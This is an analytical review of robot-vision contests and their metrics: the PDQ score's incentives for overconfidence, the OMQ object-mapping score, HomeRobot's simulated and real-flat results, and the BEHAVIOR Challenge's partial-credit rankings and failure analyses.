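If the object is a bowl, a detection that gives another class a probability of 1.0 scores zero. The lower-probability version could have scored up to √(0.45 × 0.40), or 0.42, if the detector had given all the remaining probability to "bowl". Using 1.0 also increases PDQ's divisor by one, because a false positive and a missed object replace one match. At the winner's PDQ, changing the probability to 1.0 still improves the score if the label is right for more than about 81% of the boxes that hit an object.

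A detector can easily reach 81% on those boxes while assigning them a confidence of only 0.60. Part of that uncertainty is about whether the box contains any listed object or only glare. A team can ignore that part, because confidence affects PDQ only through the scores of matches, and a false positive lowers the result by the same amount at 51% confidence as at 100%.

This was a serious flaw in a contest about robots that are confidently wrong. Skinner and colleagues had written that a robot should not give high-confidence labels to objects of unknown classes. Under their score, a team could reduce the penalty for labelling an unknown object, such as a vase, only by deleting its box. A detector that gave such objects low confidence still had an advantage, because a confidence cut-off removed more of them. But the robot could receive every remaining box marked as certain.

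The winner reported 266,587 boxes, and 57% of them matched an object. If all of them had 100% confidence, the expected calibration error is 43 percentage points. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) describes this common measure of calibration. It sorts predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gap between the stated confidence and the share that proved correct, with more weight for bands that contain more predictions. The 43-point figure counts every matched box as correct, even if it was badly placed.

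### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. Statisticians call the rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe, so it does not reward exaggeration. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other probabilities gives a worse expected score.

The Brier score, one of the rules that Harakeh and Waslander recommend for labels, is strictly proper. It squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower scores are better. If an object is a cup with a probability of 60% and otherwise a bowl, a detector that states a probability *r* for "cup" has an expected Brier score of

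$$0.6\,(1-r)^2 + 0.4\,r^2$$

If a detector is right 60% of the time, its expected squared error is 0.24 when it reports a confidence of 0.6. The error rises to 0.25 if it reports 0.5 or 0.7, and to 0.40 if it reports 1.

Under PDQ, where higher scores are better, the expected match score for a perfectly placed box around the same object is

$$0.6\sqrt{r} + 0.4\sqrt{1-r}$$

The honest answer scores 0.718, but a stated probability of about 0.69 earns the maximum, 0.721. The label part of PDQ therefore does not meet the definition, though exaggerating gains very little in this case and claiming certainty would lower the score to 0.60. The extreme values in the 2019 entries made sense because much of the detectors' doubt was about whether boxes contained anything.

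Harakeh and Waslander base their own argument mainly on position. They compare three predicted boxes around the same object, all with a stated variance of 50:

| Predicted box | Spatial quality in PDQ | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | Energy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels too small on each side | 51.9% | 20.49 | 23.10 |
| 15 pixels too large on each side | 46.0% | 20.49 | 23.10 |
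| 14 pixels too large on each side | 50.0% | 19.33 | 21.21 |

The negative log-likelihood and the energy score, both proper scoring rules, rate the two 15-pixel errors as equally bad and the 14-pixel error as slightly better, while PDQ prefers the box that is too small. Harakeh and Waslander conclude that PDQ's spatial quality is not proper. Their proof has a gap, because whether a rule is proper depends on its average score over all the outcomes that might occur, so two proper rules can disagree about a single outcome.

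Their example helps explain why shrinking boxes raises the PDQ score. A box that is too small loses less than one that is too large by the same amount, so a team that is unsure of an object's edges should report a box slightly smaller than its best estimate. Ammirato and Berg's gain of 1.75 points fits this explanation, although their detector may also have drawn boxes that were too large. Hall and colleagues had tested PDQ with a simulated detector, but it was not set up to reveal the benefit of shrinking, because it moved the corners of the true boxes at random rather than systematically making the boxes smaller.

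Harakeh and Waslander propose sorting detections into correct boxes, duplicates, badly placed boxes and false positives, and applying proper scoring rules to each group. They also collected 1,852 photographs that contain none of COCO's 80 classes. Every detection in these unfamiliar scenes is a mistake, so a tester can check how much confidence the detector assigns to its mistakes. They report that detectors trained to predict their own position errors output different levels of uncertainty for familiar, altered and unfamiliar pictures. This evaluation comes much closer to testing Sünderhauf's concern than the 2019 ranking did.

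### The organisers' case and a later change

The organisers can defend their score by noting that they recommended using it alongside mAP and published its components. Comparing the label qualities with the false positives shows that the top three entries gave their detections full confidence and were often wrong.

Setting every label probability to 1.0 did not decide every place. The published components show that the fourth team was behind mainly because it found far fewer objects. Its label quality of 0.85 suggests that it reported graded probabilities, but setting them all to 1.0 would have raised its PDQ only to about 16%, still fourth, even if every match had kept the right label.

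The score is harder to defend by the organisers' own principles. Corke and colleagues write that under a probabilistic evaluation "it is ok to be wrong, as long as uncertainty is high". The 2019 score applied this principle to the position and label of a real object but not to false positives, which include all labels on unknown objects.

The penalty for false positives seems to have changed later. In *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Probabilistic Object Detection*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2021) extended their 2020 entry, which Lyu (2020) had described in *Probabilistic Object Detection via Deep Ensembles*, and tested it on the contest's validation scenes. They had 58,961 matches averaging 0.409, 112,689 false positives and 29,128 missed objects. They print the original PDQ formula, which gives 12.0% for these figures, but report 22.6%.

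Their figure can be reproduced only if each false positive adds an average of 0.165 to the divisor instead of 1. The results list an "average FP" value of 0.835, and 0.165 is one minus that value. The same calculation reproduces their scores at four other cut-offs. When they kept only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, each false positive added an average of 0.73. The scoring software had probably begun to weight each false positive by its stated confidence, so that labelling an unknown vase "bottle" would add 0.99 to the divisor at 99% confidence and 0.40 at 40%.

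The March 2019 leaderboard fits the original penalty, so the change came later. Lyu and colleagues do not mention the change, and in the invitation to the 2020 round Hall writes only that PDQ penalises both overconfident and underconfident detections, so it is unclear whether the new penalty already applied to that contest.

The change made doubtful boxes cheap to report. Lyu and colleagues got their best result in this series with a cut-off of just 0.018, whereas Ammirato and Berg had needed 0.5. But it did not remove the reward for exaggeration. Consider a box that is equally likely to hold a correctly labelled cup or nothing, again with a spatial quality of 0.45. At a PDQ of 22.6%, adding one to the divisor costs as much as losing 0.226 from the sum of match scores. An honest 0.5 has an expected value of

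$$0.5\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.5} - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.226 \approx 0.18$$

Claiming certainty has a higher one:

$$0.5\sqrt{0.45} - 0.5 \times 0.226 \approx 0.22$$

Lyu and colleagues kept graded labels, with an average label quality of about 0.5, but adopted other adjustments from 2019. They shrank boxes by 10%, the best of four settings they tried. Although they designed their system to estimate uncertainty, they set the position variance to 30% of box size. Dropout, the method behind MC-Dropout SSD, raised their PDQ by between 0.03 and 0.21 points, while shrinking boxes by 10% instead of 5% raised it by 0.49.

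### What the results still show about robot vision

The criticism affects the high number of missed objects least, because the cut-off explains only some of the misses. When Ammirato and Berg kept every box, their detector still missed 7,978 of the 15,240 objects in their validation scene, or 52%, and reported 41,771 false positives. Lyu and colleagues did clearly better with their lowest cut-off, missing 33% of the objects in the validation set, but they had nearly two false positives for each match.

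The total number of objects in the test set is uncertain. The results imply 296,367, but Skinner and colleagues list 187,487, and neither they nor Corke and colleagues explain the difference. The larger total is more plausible because Skinner and colleagues also list only 56,578 objects for the validation set, where Lyu and colleagues matched as many as 62,338. If the larger total is right, the winner's 48% is correct. However, it is a share of all object appearances in single frames, so a robot that misses a cup in one frame may find it in the next.

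The detector also performed poorly in rendered rooms when measured by mAP instead of PDQ. Mask R-CNN's mAP fell from 42.2% on photographs to 12.09% in the validation scene, a drop too large to ignore even though the two tests used different classes. Further training on simulated homes recovered only two points. But the comparison does not separate the effect of rendering from that of the robot's viewpoints, so a detector might do better from the same camera positions in a real home.

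The entries also support Hall and colleagues' finding that ordinary boxes are too precise. Stating an error of a few pixels more than doubled Ammirato and Berg's score, so a robot should not treat the edges of a detector's box as exact. But setting the error to a fixed percentage of box size gives good and bad boxes of the same size equal uncertainty, so the high scores don't show that the detectors could distinguish their good boxes from their bad ones.

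## Contests in which the robot chooses where to look

The 2019 challenge used finished recordings, which cannot show whether a robot looks in the right places. A robot that chooses its own route may drive past a dark kettle without a closer look, stop searching while a room is still unexplored, or turn so that the cup it is approaching leaves the picture. A recording contains only the views along one route, so if an entry would have turned left where the recorded robot turned right, the views it would have seen are missing. For this reason, *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review of robots that control their own cameras, notes that recorded trajectories cannot be used to evaluate the choice of actions.

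Physical contests such as Amazon's let the robot choose where to look. But as Hall, Talbot and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Robotic Vision Scene Understanding Challenge*, they are infrequent and expensive, and they mostly compare whole systems. Hall and colleagues, several of whom had built the 2019 challenge, used a simulator instead. It can render the view from wherever the robot moves and start every entry from the same spot.

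### Mapping the objects in a building

The Robotic Vision Scene Understanding Challenge opened in June 2020. A simulated robot explores a building and produces a map of the objects in it. For each object, the map gives a 3D box with a position and size, plus a probability for each of 25 classes, such as cup, chair or sink. Roboticists call this semantic SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). Unlike in the 2019 contest, a cup that the robot misses in one frame but finds in the next counts as found. But if the software maps the same cup in two places, the second is a false positive.

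The scenes represent five places, which range from a room of about 19 square metres to a company building of about 480, according to *BenchBot Environments for Active Robotics (BEAR)*. Each place comes in five versions, two of them at night, and any two versions differ by 8 to 27 added or removed objects. Teams received the true maps for two of the places and were tested on the other three.

The published class counts total only 1,074 objects across the 15 test scenes, 296 of them chairs. Spoons, beds and toilets are on the list of classes but appear in no test scene, so a bed on a team's map is always a mistake. The scores therefore depend heavily on chairs and books and barely measure performance on most kitchen items.

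In the contest's second task, scene change detection, the robot explores the same place twice. Between the visits the organisers add some objects and remove others, and they may also switch from day to night. The robot has to produce a map of only the changed objects, with a probability that each was added or removed. The organisers left detecting moved objects for a future contest.

### Three levels of control

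Each task came in three modes. In passive mode, the software could only send the robot to the next stop on a fixed route and always received the robot's true position, which was close to working from a recording. In the first active mode, the software still received the true position but had to choose the route itself, with commands such as "move forward 1 m" or "rotate 60°". A collision ended the run.

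In the hardest mode, the robot is not given its true position and has to estimate it by dead reckoning, adding up its movements as measured by its wheels. Hall and colleagues give the example of a robot that travels 1.1 metres when its wheel measurements indicate 1 metre. Such errors accumulate, so a robot that returns to a room after a long tour may map a chair it has already seen as a second chair half a metre away.

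Any drop in a team's score from the passive mode to the first active mode shows the effect of having to choose its own route. Any further drop in the second active mode shows the effect of not knowing exactly where the robot is.

The score, object map quality (OMQ), is an adaptation of PDQ. The quality *q* of a match is again the geometric mean of a spatial quality and a label quality. The spatial quality is now the volume that the reported box shares with the true one, divided by the total volume they cover, so teams no longer state how uncertain they are of a position. The whole map scores

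$$OMQ = \frac{\sum_i q_i}{N_{\text{match}} + N_{\text{missed}} + \sum_j c_j}$$

where *c_j* is the highest class probability that the software gave to false positive *j*. Suppose a scene has 70 objects, and a robot maps 50 of them with an average quality of 0.7 but also reports 30 objects that do not exist. If it gives these a confidence of 90%, it scores 35/97, or 0.36. At 30% confidence it would score 35/79, or 0.44.

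Hall and colleagues write that the 2019 challenge's software already weighted false positives in the same way by then, although no paper had formally described the change. This confirms the explanation for the surprisingly high PDQ that Lyu and colleagues later reported.

### Few entrants and low scores

In *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*, Deitke, Batra and colleagues (2022), who include three of the challenge's organisers, report the best results up to that year. The best object map scored 0.39, in passive mode with the robot's true position supplied. Matches were often good, with a quality of up to 0.72, but too many boxes on the maps matched no real object. Such false detections had also lowered scores in 2019, and combining many views evidently did not remove them.

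Teams that entered both the passive and the active mode typically scored about 0.06 lower in the active one, even though their robots could choose where to look. Deitke and colleagues explain that these teams had worked on building a map from a given series of images, not on exploring. The comparison is inexact because the 2020 design used different versions of each building for the two modes. The passive runs included night scenes, while the active runs took place by day. If the later rounds kept this arrangement, poor light cannot explain the lower active scores.

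The best score for change detection in 2022 was 0.25. All the entrants mapped the building twice and compared the maps, which combines the errors of both. If the software has a 70% chance of finding each object on each visit, it has a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of finding an unchanged object on only one visit and reporting it as added or removed. With 50 unchanged objects, that makes an average of 21 false changes, about as many as the real ones. In practice, the software may miss an object hidden behind a sofa both times, which would reduce the number, while a switch from day to night could increase it.

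Hardly any teams tried the hardest mode, which combines active control with an uncertain position. In 2021 the organisers offered their largest prizes for it, according to *CVPR 2021 WS* (2021). The best object map would win $800 and a graphics processor, compared with $300 in passive mode. By late 2022, Deitke and colleagues knew of no attempt at object mapping in the hardest mode. *CVPR 2022 WS* (2022) lists five ranked teams, led by one from Tata Consultancy Services and one from the Korean university KAIST. The same two teams won in 2023, when the organisers stopped giving prizes for passive mode. *CVPR 2023 WS* (2023) gives no scores, and none from the 2020 and 2021 rounds appear to be public.

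PointNav, a more popular contest that Deitke and colleagues also describe, shows how much a missing position can matter. A simulated robot has to reach a point given by coordinates, for example 5 metres north and 3 metres west of its start. In 2020 the organisers removed the robot's position sensor and added noise to its movements and camera images. That year's winner reached the goal in only 28% of runs. The next year's winner reached it in 96%, when even a robot with a perfect position sensor could have reached it in at most 99% under the same conditions. Entrants thus largely solved the problem within a year of the rule change. The Scene Understanding Challenge posed a similar problem but had too few entrants to test whether the PointNav solution would carry over to object maps.

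The organisers had also planned for tests outside the simulator. *BenchBot* (Talbot, Hall and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest's software, which gives an entry the same commands and sensor data whether the robot is simulated or real, so a team can run its code on both without changing it. In 2021 the organisers offered the best teams a run on a real robot in their laboratory, but they do not seem to have published any results.

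### Fetching a named object

The HomeRobot challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, required the robot to act on what it saw. Given an instruction of the form "move the cup from the couch to the chair", the robot had to find the cup in an unfamiliar home, pick it up, find a chair and put the cup on it. A run succeeded if the object ended up anywhere on a piece of furniture of the right kind. Yenamandra, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), a group of organisers and entrants, report the results in *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes*.

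The first stage took place in 60 simulated homes. Teams could train and practise in 48 of them, while the test homes were hidden and contained kinds of objects that did not occur in the public ones, so the test was open-set relative to the contest's own data. But the robot was told the name of the object, and many teams used detectors such as Detic, which accept names as text and were trained on a huge range of web images. The contest therefore tested whether a robot could find an unfamiliar object by name, but not what it would do with one that nobody had mentioned.

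The simulator did not model the gripper's contact with an object, so the robot picked things up with a single command. Placing was more realistic, and objects could roll off the furniture.

The organisers supplied two complete programs as baselines, one following hand-written rules and the other using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Of 61 teams, 21 reached the final leaderboard and seven beat both baselines. The winner, UniTeam, completed 10.8% of its 250 test runs, compared with 0.8% for the better baseline. The next two teams, Rulai and KuzHum, completed 3.2% (eight runs) and 2.4% (six runs). UniTeam was the clear winner, but the order behind it is not reliable, since KuzHum was ahead of Rulai on a second hidden set of runs.

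### What went wrong in the simulated homes

Yenamandra and colleagues call perception the main bottleneck. They base this on the teams' reports and do not count how many runs failed for each reason. UniTeam wrote that in most of its failed runs, the robot either did not detect the object or the furniture, or mistook something else for it. In one example, the detector labelled the floor a table, and the robot would have put a knife there if UniTeam's software did not ignore anything at floor level that was labelled as furniture.

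The detectors often labelled the wrong furniture with very high confidence, a mistake of the kind Sünderhauf had warned about, so their confidence scores were only a partial guide. UniTeam accepted objects at a lower confidence than furniture, because a high cut-off made the robot overlook small objects and a low one made it deliver them to the wrong place.

Other failures came from the link between looking and moving. The rule-based baseline had to see an object to pick it up, but it sometimes lost sight of the object while moving toward the furniture. UniTeam's robot turned left and right to find the object again. The baseline also went to the nearest piece of furniture with the right label, even if the label was doubtful, and sometimes moved back and forth between two positions until its time ran out. A detector could score well on recorded video from the same homes and still cause these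 failures.

The baselines carried out their four steps in a fixed order, without retrying. UniTeam's robot checked whether it was holding the object and resumed its search if it was not. KuzHum's robot made up to ten attempts to get the object into a position for picking before searching again. *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report* (Kuzma, Humennyy and Partsey, 2024) describes KuzHum's result as a sevenfold improvement on the learned baseline. Success on the second hidden set rose from 0.4% to 2.8%, or from one successful run to seven. The team had improved detection, placing and retries together, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

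KuzHum also had trouble training the robot to place objects. After longer training, the robot sometimes dropped the object at the start of a run, even though its average reward had risen. This failure had nothing to do with vision, but a reader would not be able to tell from the final score whether the robot had dropped the object or misidentified the table.

### Replacing one part with the right answer

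Replacing a robot's vision with the ground truth and running the same robot again can show how much vision contributes to failure. This is easy in a simulator, and the organisers tried it before the contest. *HomeRobot* (2023) reports a substantial drop in performance when Detic's output replaced the true outlines. KuzHum saw the same with the learned baseline, whose success rate fell sharply on every skill.

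The size of the effect depends on the other steps. Suppose a robot succeeds at seeing, navigating, grasping and placing with probabilities of 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and that these are independent. It then completes the task with a probability of

$$0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \approx 0.30$$

With perfect vision, the first factor becomes 1 and the result rises to 0.43. The same calculation works for the other steps:

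| Step replaced by a perfect one | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Seeing | 43% |
| Navigating | 34% |
| Grasping | 50% |
| Placing | 38% |

In this example, vision is a serious weakness, but more than half of the runs would fail even with perfect vision, and better grasping would help more. The gain in percentage points can also be misleading. If grasping succeeded only 20% of the time, perfect vision would raise the total from 10% to 14%, a gain of four points instead of 13, although the robot's vision and the ratio between the two totals would be unchanged.

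The steps are not independent if the same thing causes trouble at several of them. A drinking glass, for example, is hard to see and hard to grip. If the robot would have dropped every object it overlooks, perfect vision would leave the total at 30%.

Errors can also pass from one step to the next. For example, a misjudged position can make the gripper miss, so correct positions would improve grasping too. If the grasping success rate rose from 0.6 to 0.8, perfect vision would raise the overall success rate to 58%, compared with 43% in the table.

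Retries also raise the success rate. If the robot notices a failed grasp and gets one more independent attempt, its grasping success rate rises from 0.6 to 0.84, and it completes the whole task 42% of the time, almost as often as it would with perfect vision. This fits the organisers' finding that the best teams had put much of their effort into detecting and correcting errors. Retries matter even more in longer chores, such as those of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, where more steps can fail.

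KuzHum notes that the baseline's learned skills had been trained with the true outlines. When Detic's outlines replaced these, the skills received flickering and incomplete outlines that they had never encountered in training. The drop therefore reflects both Detic's errors and the fact that the skills had not been trained on such errors. Training with Detic from the start might have made the drop smaller.

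Another way to estimate how much recognition matters is to make the objects easy to recognise instead of supplying the answer. In MultiON, another contest that Deitke and colleagues review, a simulated robot has to visit several objects in a set order. The 2022 winner succeeded in 60% of runs when the objects were coloured cylinders and in 40% when they were realistic household objects. The robot explored the same way in both cases, so recognition probably accounts for most of the 20-point difference.

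### Three runs in a real flat

According to AI Habitat's *NeurIPS 2023 HomeRobot*, the top three teams from the simulated stage went on to a real-world stage in a mock apartment in Fremont, California, that belonged to FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. The organisers ran the teams' code on a Stretch, a light and fairly cheap wheeled robot with one arm. None of the three teams had a Stretch of their own.

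Each team got three runs, in which the robot had to move a plastic cup, a toy animal and a toy lemon. Under the published rules, any collision with the flat or its furniture ended a run as a failure. During the tests, though, the robots occasionally bumped into furniture while exploring, and Yenamandra and colleagues report stopping a run only after the third collision.

| Entry | Simulated homes, final set | Simulated homes, second set | Real flat |
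|---|---|---|---|
| UniTeam | 10.8% | 6.0% | 33.3% |
| Rulai | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0% |
| KuzHum | 2.4% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Rule-based baseline | 0.8% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Learned baseline | 0.0% | 0.4% | 66.6% |

Yenamandra and colleagues conclude from UniTeam's wins in both the simulated and real stages that the simulation predicted the real results. But the learned baseline completed no runs on the final simulated set and then did better than every team in the real flat.

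There were too few real-world runs to judge the simulator. UniTeam's 33.3% is one success in three runs. A robot with a true success rate of 20% has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs and a 10% chance of succeeding at least twice. A team that fails all three could still have a true rate of up to about 60%. Yenamandra, Ramachandran and colleagues report in the abstract of *HomeRobot* that the baselines succeeded only 20% of the time in earlier real-world tests. The learned baseline's 66.6%, or two successes in three runs, may therefore have been largely luck.

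The organisers also published partial success scores, which in the simulator give credit for each of the four steps. In the real flat, UniTeam scored 100% for partial success but completed only one run in three. The last step is placing the object, so these two figures cannot both be right under the simulator's definition. It is unclear how the organisers calculated partial success in the real flat.

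Robots usually do worse outside the simulator. In a 2020 navigation contest, Deitke and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly on the real robot, which they attribute to differences in the camera images, the motors and details such as soft carpets. The higher success rates in Fremont don't contradict this, because the two HomeRobot stages differed in difficulty. The real stage used one flat and three objects, while the simulated stage used a dozen homes and many kinds of objects. Rulai found that a detector trained on ordinary photographs produced many false positives in the simulated rooms, so the rendering may have made objects harder to detect there. But grasping was easier in the simulator, where it took a single command.

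A fair comparison would need a simulated copy of the real flat, the same objects in both, and many more runs. The organisers spent about ten hours on the real-world tests, so fifty runs for each of the three teams would probably take more than a hundred hours. Yenamandra and colleagues say they had only one flat because setting it up was expensive, and suggest that future contests spread the runs over several sites.

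## The BEHAVIOR Challenge and whole chores in simulated houses

In the HomeRobot contest, a robot had to move a single object. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which a Stanford group first held in 2025, a robot has to finish a whole chore, such as clearing food from a table into the fridge or cooking bacon. People steering the simulated robot took 6.6 minutes on average to finish a 2025 chore, and about 14 minutes to finish the longest.

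The chores come from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 everyday activities that the group modelled in simulation. In Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics* (2025), Ruohan Zhang, who co-led the project, says that nobody knew whether current robots were ready for such tasks and that the contest would show where the field stands. The organisers' overviews, BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) and BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), list 50 chores for the first edition and 100 for the second, including the original 50. The second edition has seven scenes, four of them new.

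### What the robot sees and what changes between runs

The default robot has a wheeled base, a torso that bends, two arms, and cameras in its head and on both wrists. Under the BEHAVIOR Challenge's 2026 *Evaluation and Rules*, its software receives colour images, depth images and readings of the robot's own joints and movements. It may not receive the outlines or positions of objects, or the robot's position in the house.

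The 2025 rules were looser. On the standard track, teams could also use the exact outline of every object in view, which spared them much of the work of object detection. On a second, "privileged" track, they could use any information from the simulator, including the position of every object. The winners used only colour images and the robot's own state.

The organisers supplied 200 training demonstrations of each chore, recorded by people who steered the robot remotely, for a total of 10,000 in 2025 and 20,000 (1,950 hours) in 2026. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025), the winners' report on the first edition, explains that when an operator failed at a step, the simulation went back to the start of that step. The demonstrations therefore show almost no mistakes and almost no recoveries from them.

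The organisers change the robot's starting position and the placement of the objects that matter for the chore between runs. The chores and the kinds of object are the same as in the demonstrations, so the contest mostly tests ordinary variation and does not create open-set conditions. There is also some distribution shift, because the demonstrations happened to use easier layouts than the test runs.

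### Scoring an unfinished chore

The organisers write the goal of each chore as a list of conditions, for example that a certain object is inside a certain container. A run's score, *Q*, is the share of these conditions that hold when the run ends:

$$Q = \frac{\text{goal conditions met at the end}}{\text{all goal conditions}}$$

The challenge ranks entries by *Q*, averaged over each chore's runs and then over all chores. The complete success rate counts only the runs in which every condition holds.

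Sorting vegetables shows how far the two can diverge. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, describe the entry that came second in 2026 and list its results for every chore. In one round of ten runs, the robot had an average *Q* of 0.731 for the vegetables but never finished the job. The figure fits a goal with 13 conditions, of which the robot met 95 out of 130 over the ten runs. It typically met nine or ten and left three or four unmet. If it had an independent 73.1% chance of meeting each condition, it would meet all of them in only

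$$0.731^{13} \approx 0.017$$

or about one run in sixty. In the next round, *Q* was lower, at 0.669, but the robot sorted everything in one of the ten runs. The partial score and the complete success rate thus disagree about which round went better.

Turning on a radio apparently has only one condition, so its *Q* and its complete success rate are always equal (both were 70% in the first round). In the ranking, a chore with one condition counts as much as one with thirteen.

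Partial credit makes it possible to compare systems that rarely finish a chore. But a half-sorted kitchen may be of little use to its owner. The organisers also deduct nothing for damage that the goal doesn't mention, so a robot can knock over a vase and still get full marks.

### The 2025 ranking

Eighteen teams entered the first edition. Teams reported their own results on public test runs, and the organisers then ran the top five entries on hidden ones, ten for each chore. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* gives these scores:

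| Place | Team | *Q*, public | Complete, public | *Q*, hidden | Complete, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot Learning Collective | 0.261 | 11.2% | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Comet (NVIDIA) | 0.183 | 14.4% | 0.251 | 11.4% |
| 3 | SimpleAI Robot | 0.194 | 14.0% | 0.159 | 10.8% |
| 4 | The North Star (Huawei) | 0.170 | 12.8% | 0.120 | 7.6% |
| 5 | Embodied Intelligence | 0.111 | 6.2% | 0.095 | 5.2% |

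The winners were three independent researchers who spent about $13,000, most of it from a sponsor. They adapted π0.5, a published vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns images and an instruction into robot movements. Because the list of chores was fixed, they replaced the written instruction with a learned code for each chore.

The winners led narrowly on the hidden runs, completing 62 of 500 chores to Comet's 57. On the public runs, three other teams completed more chores than the winners, who came out ahead through partial credit. Comet's public figures are hard to interpret because, as He and colleagues note, the team had not finished its evaluation when it submitted them. Its own report, *Openpi Comet* (2025), gives a validation *Q* of 0.345, well above its score on the hidden runs. The overall ranking also did not hold for every chore. According to *RoboHarness* (2026), Comet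 scored 1.0 for turning on the radio and the winners scored 0.6.

### The 12% in the press

ZDNet Korea (2026) reported in April that robots safely complete only about 12% of the tasks they would have to do in real homes. It took the figure from a Forbes article about the AI Index, Stanford's yearly survey of artificial intelligence. The article contrasts it with a success rate of 89.4% in controlled simulations.

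ZDNet Korea doesn't give the number of homes, robots or attempts, and it is unclear which experiment the 12% comes from. The figure is close to the result of the contest winners, who completed 12.4% of the hidden runs, all in a simulator. The article also says that the best team on BEHAVIOR-1K reached about 25%, with a lower rate of complete success, which fits the winners' *Q* of 0.26 and their 12.4%.

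So the 12% may well be a result from the simulated contest that someone described as a result from real homes. The match does not prove this, since the article presents the two figures as separate findings and the contest measures only whether a robot meets the goal, not whether it acts safely. But nothing in the organisers' published results supports a claim about real homes, and the figure should not be used as one unless someone can identify the trial behind it. If it does come from the contest, the contrast with 89.4% is also misleading, because both numbers would then describe simulated robots. The gap would show that whole chores are harder than the other tasks, not that robots fail once they leave the simulator.

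### The second edition

The organisers scheduled the 2026 results for 4 November. He and colleagues reproduce the top of the official ranking, which uses 20 hidden runs for each chore:

| Place | Team | *Q* | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2 | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 3 | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 4 | Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| 5 | Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% |
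| 6 | XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% |

The best complete success rates in the two tables, 12.4% and later 48.2%, come from different tests. In the later test, half of the chores were new, teams could bring a different robot, and the time limit fell from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time.

The 50 chores that appear in both editions allow a better comparison. On the public runs for these chores, He and colleagues' entry, IF1001, averaged a *Q* of 0.588 and completed 38.1%, compared with 0.261 and 11.2% for the 2025 winners. The shorter time limit should have lowered the later scores, so it cannot explain the increase. IF1001 scored slightly higher on the new chores, with a *Q* of 0.639.

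The 2025 winners, now a larger team, came ninth in the second edition. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports a *Q* of 0.371 for their learned policy on the shared chores, up from 0.260. These are the team's own measurements, because the organisers checked only the highest-placed entries. The team kept its basic design, trained it for longer and on more chores, and fixed several errors. IF1001 (He and colleagues) used a different kind of network, which predicts the next moments of video together with the robot's movements. IF1001 credits much of its success to this change, but did not test it separately under equal conditions.

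### How the winners explained failed runs

After the 2025 contest, the winners reviewed runs of 15 of the 50 chores and chose reasons for the failures from a list. The most common reason, accounting for about a third of the failures, was dexterity: the robot could not reliably pick things up or let go of them. The second was doing steps in the wrong order, and the third was confused behaviour in situations that the demonstrations had not covered. Rarer reasons included falling over, searching the same area repeatedly, and getting stuck.

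The list has no entry for perception, so the analysis does not show what share of failures perception caused. The closest label covers the head camera's limited view, which misses the floor in front of the robot and shelves above its head. As in Amazon's contest, some perception errors were probably mistaken for clumsy grasps. The team labeled failures by what it saw go wrong and did not rerun them with one suspected cause removed.

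When the robot stopped working too early, the team had counted this as an error of order. The cause was in the training data and could not have been seen in the failed runs alone. Many demonstrations continued for a while after the chore was done, and the robot had learned from them to stop too early. For 2026 the team cut the extra footage.

Larchenko and colleagues then labelled failures on ten chores for both of their entries, dividing a run equally among its reasons when it failed for more than one. Complete success rose from 20% to 36%. The number of runs lost to errors of order fell from 13.0 to 6.7, and the number lost to the robot falling over fell from 7.2 to 4.5, while the number lost to dexterity rose from 29.8 to 32.2. With ten runs per chore, dexterity's share of the failures rose from 37% to 50%, even though the team noticed that the robot had become better at recovering from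 failed grasps. The team attributes this to more runs getting as far as the difficult grasps. Vision errors could increase in the same way, because a robot that falls over on its way to the fridge fails before it has to find the milk.

### How much of the difficulty is visual

Some of the largest gains came without better vision. The 2025 robot often closed its gripper on empty air and then did nothing more, because the demonstrations rarely showed a robot reopening its gripper after a failed grasp. The winners added a rule that opened the gripper if it had closed at a stage of the chore where it never closed in the demonstrations. On 13 chores with three runs each, the rule multiplied *Q* by 2.2. The missed grasp may still have been a visual error, but the robot lost most of the run because it could not recover.

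Robots also fail when they cannot remember what they have already done. A robot that has just picked up the radio sees almost the same picture as one that is about to put it back, so it could recognize the radio perfectly and still not know what to do next. The winners therefore had their network estimate which stage the chore had reached, and changed the estimate only when at least two of the last three predictions supported the change.

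The 2025 winners also found that image quality mattered little. A fault in their rented computers visibly degraded the rendered images but had only a very small effect on success. Sharper rendering did not help much either, but the network always received images of 224 by 224 pixels, so this does not show how much a more detailed view would help.

Embodied Intelligence, the best team on the privileged track, could look up the exact position of every object, yet its *Q* on the hidden runs was little more than a third of the winners'. The teams differed in many other ways, so this shows only that knowing the exact positions does not guarantee a good result.

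He and colleagues also picked the best result for each starting scene from all their tests, which the rules forbid for a submission. This raised complete success to 79.5%, so in most scenes the chore was within what their system could see and do. The figure is weaker evidence of what a better robot would achieve, because a robot with a 40% chance of success would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 78% of the time.

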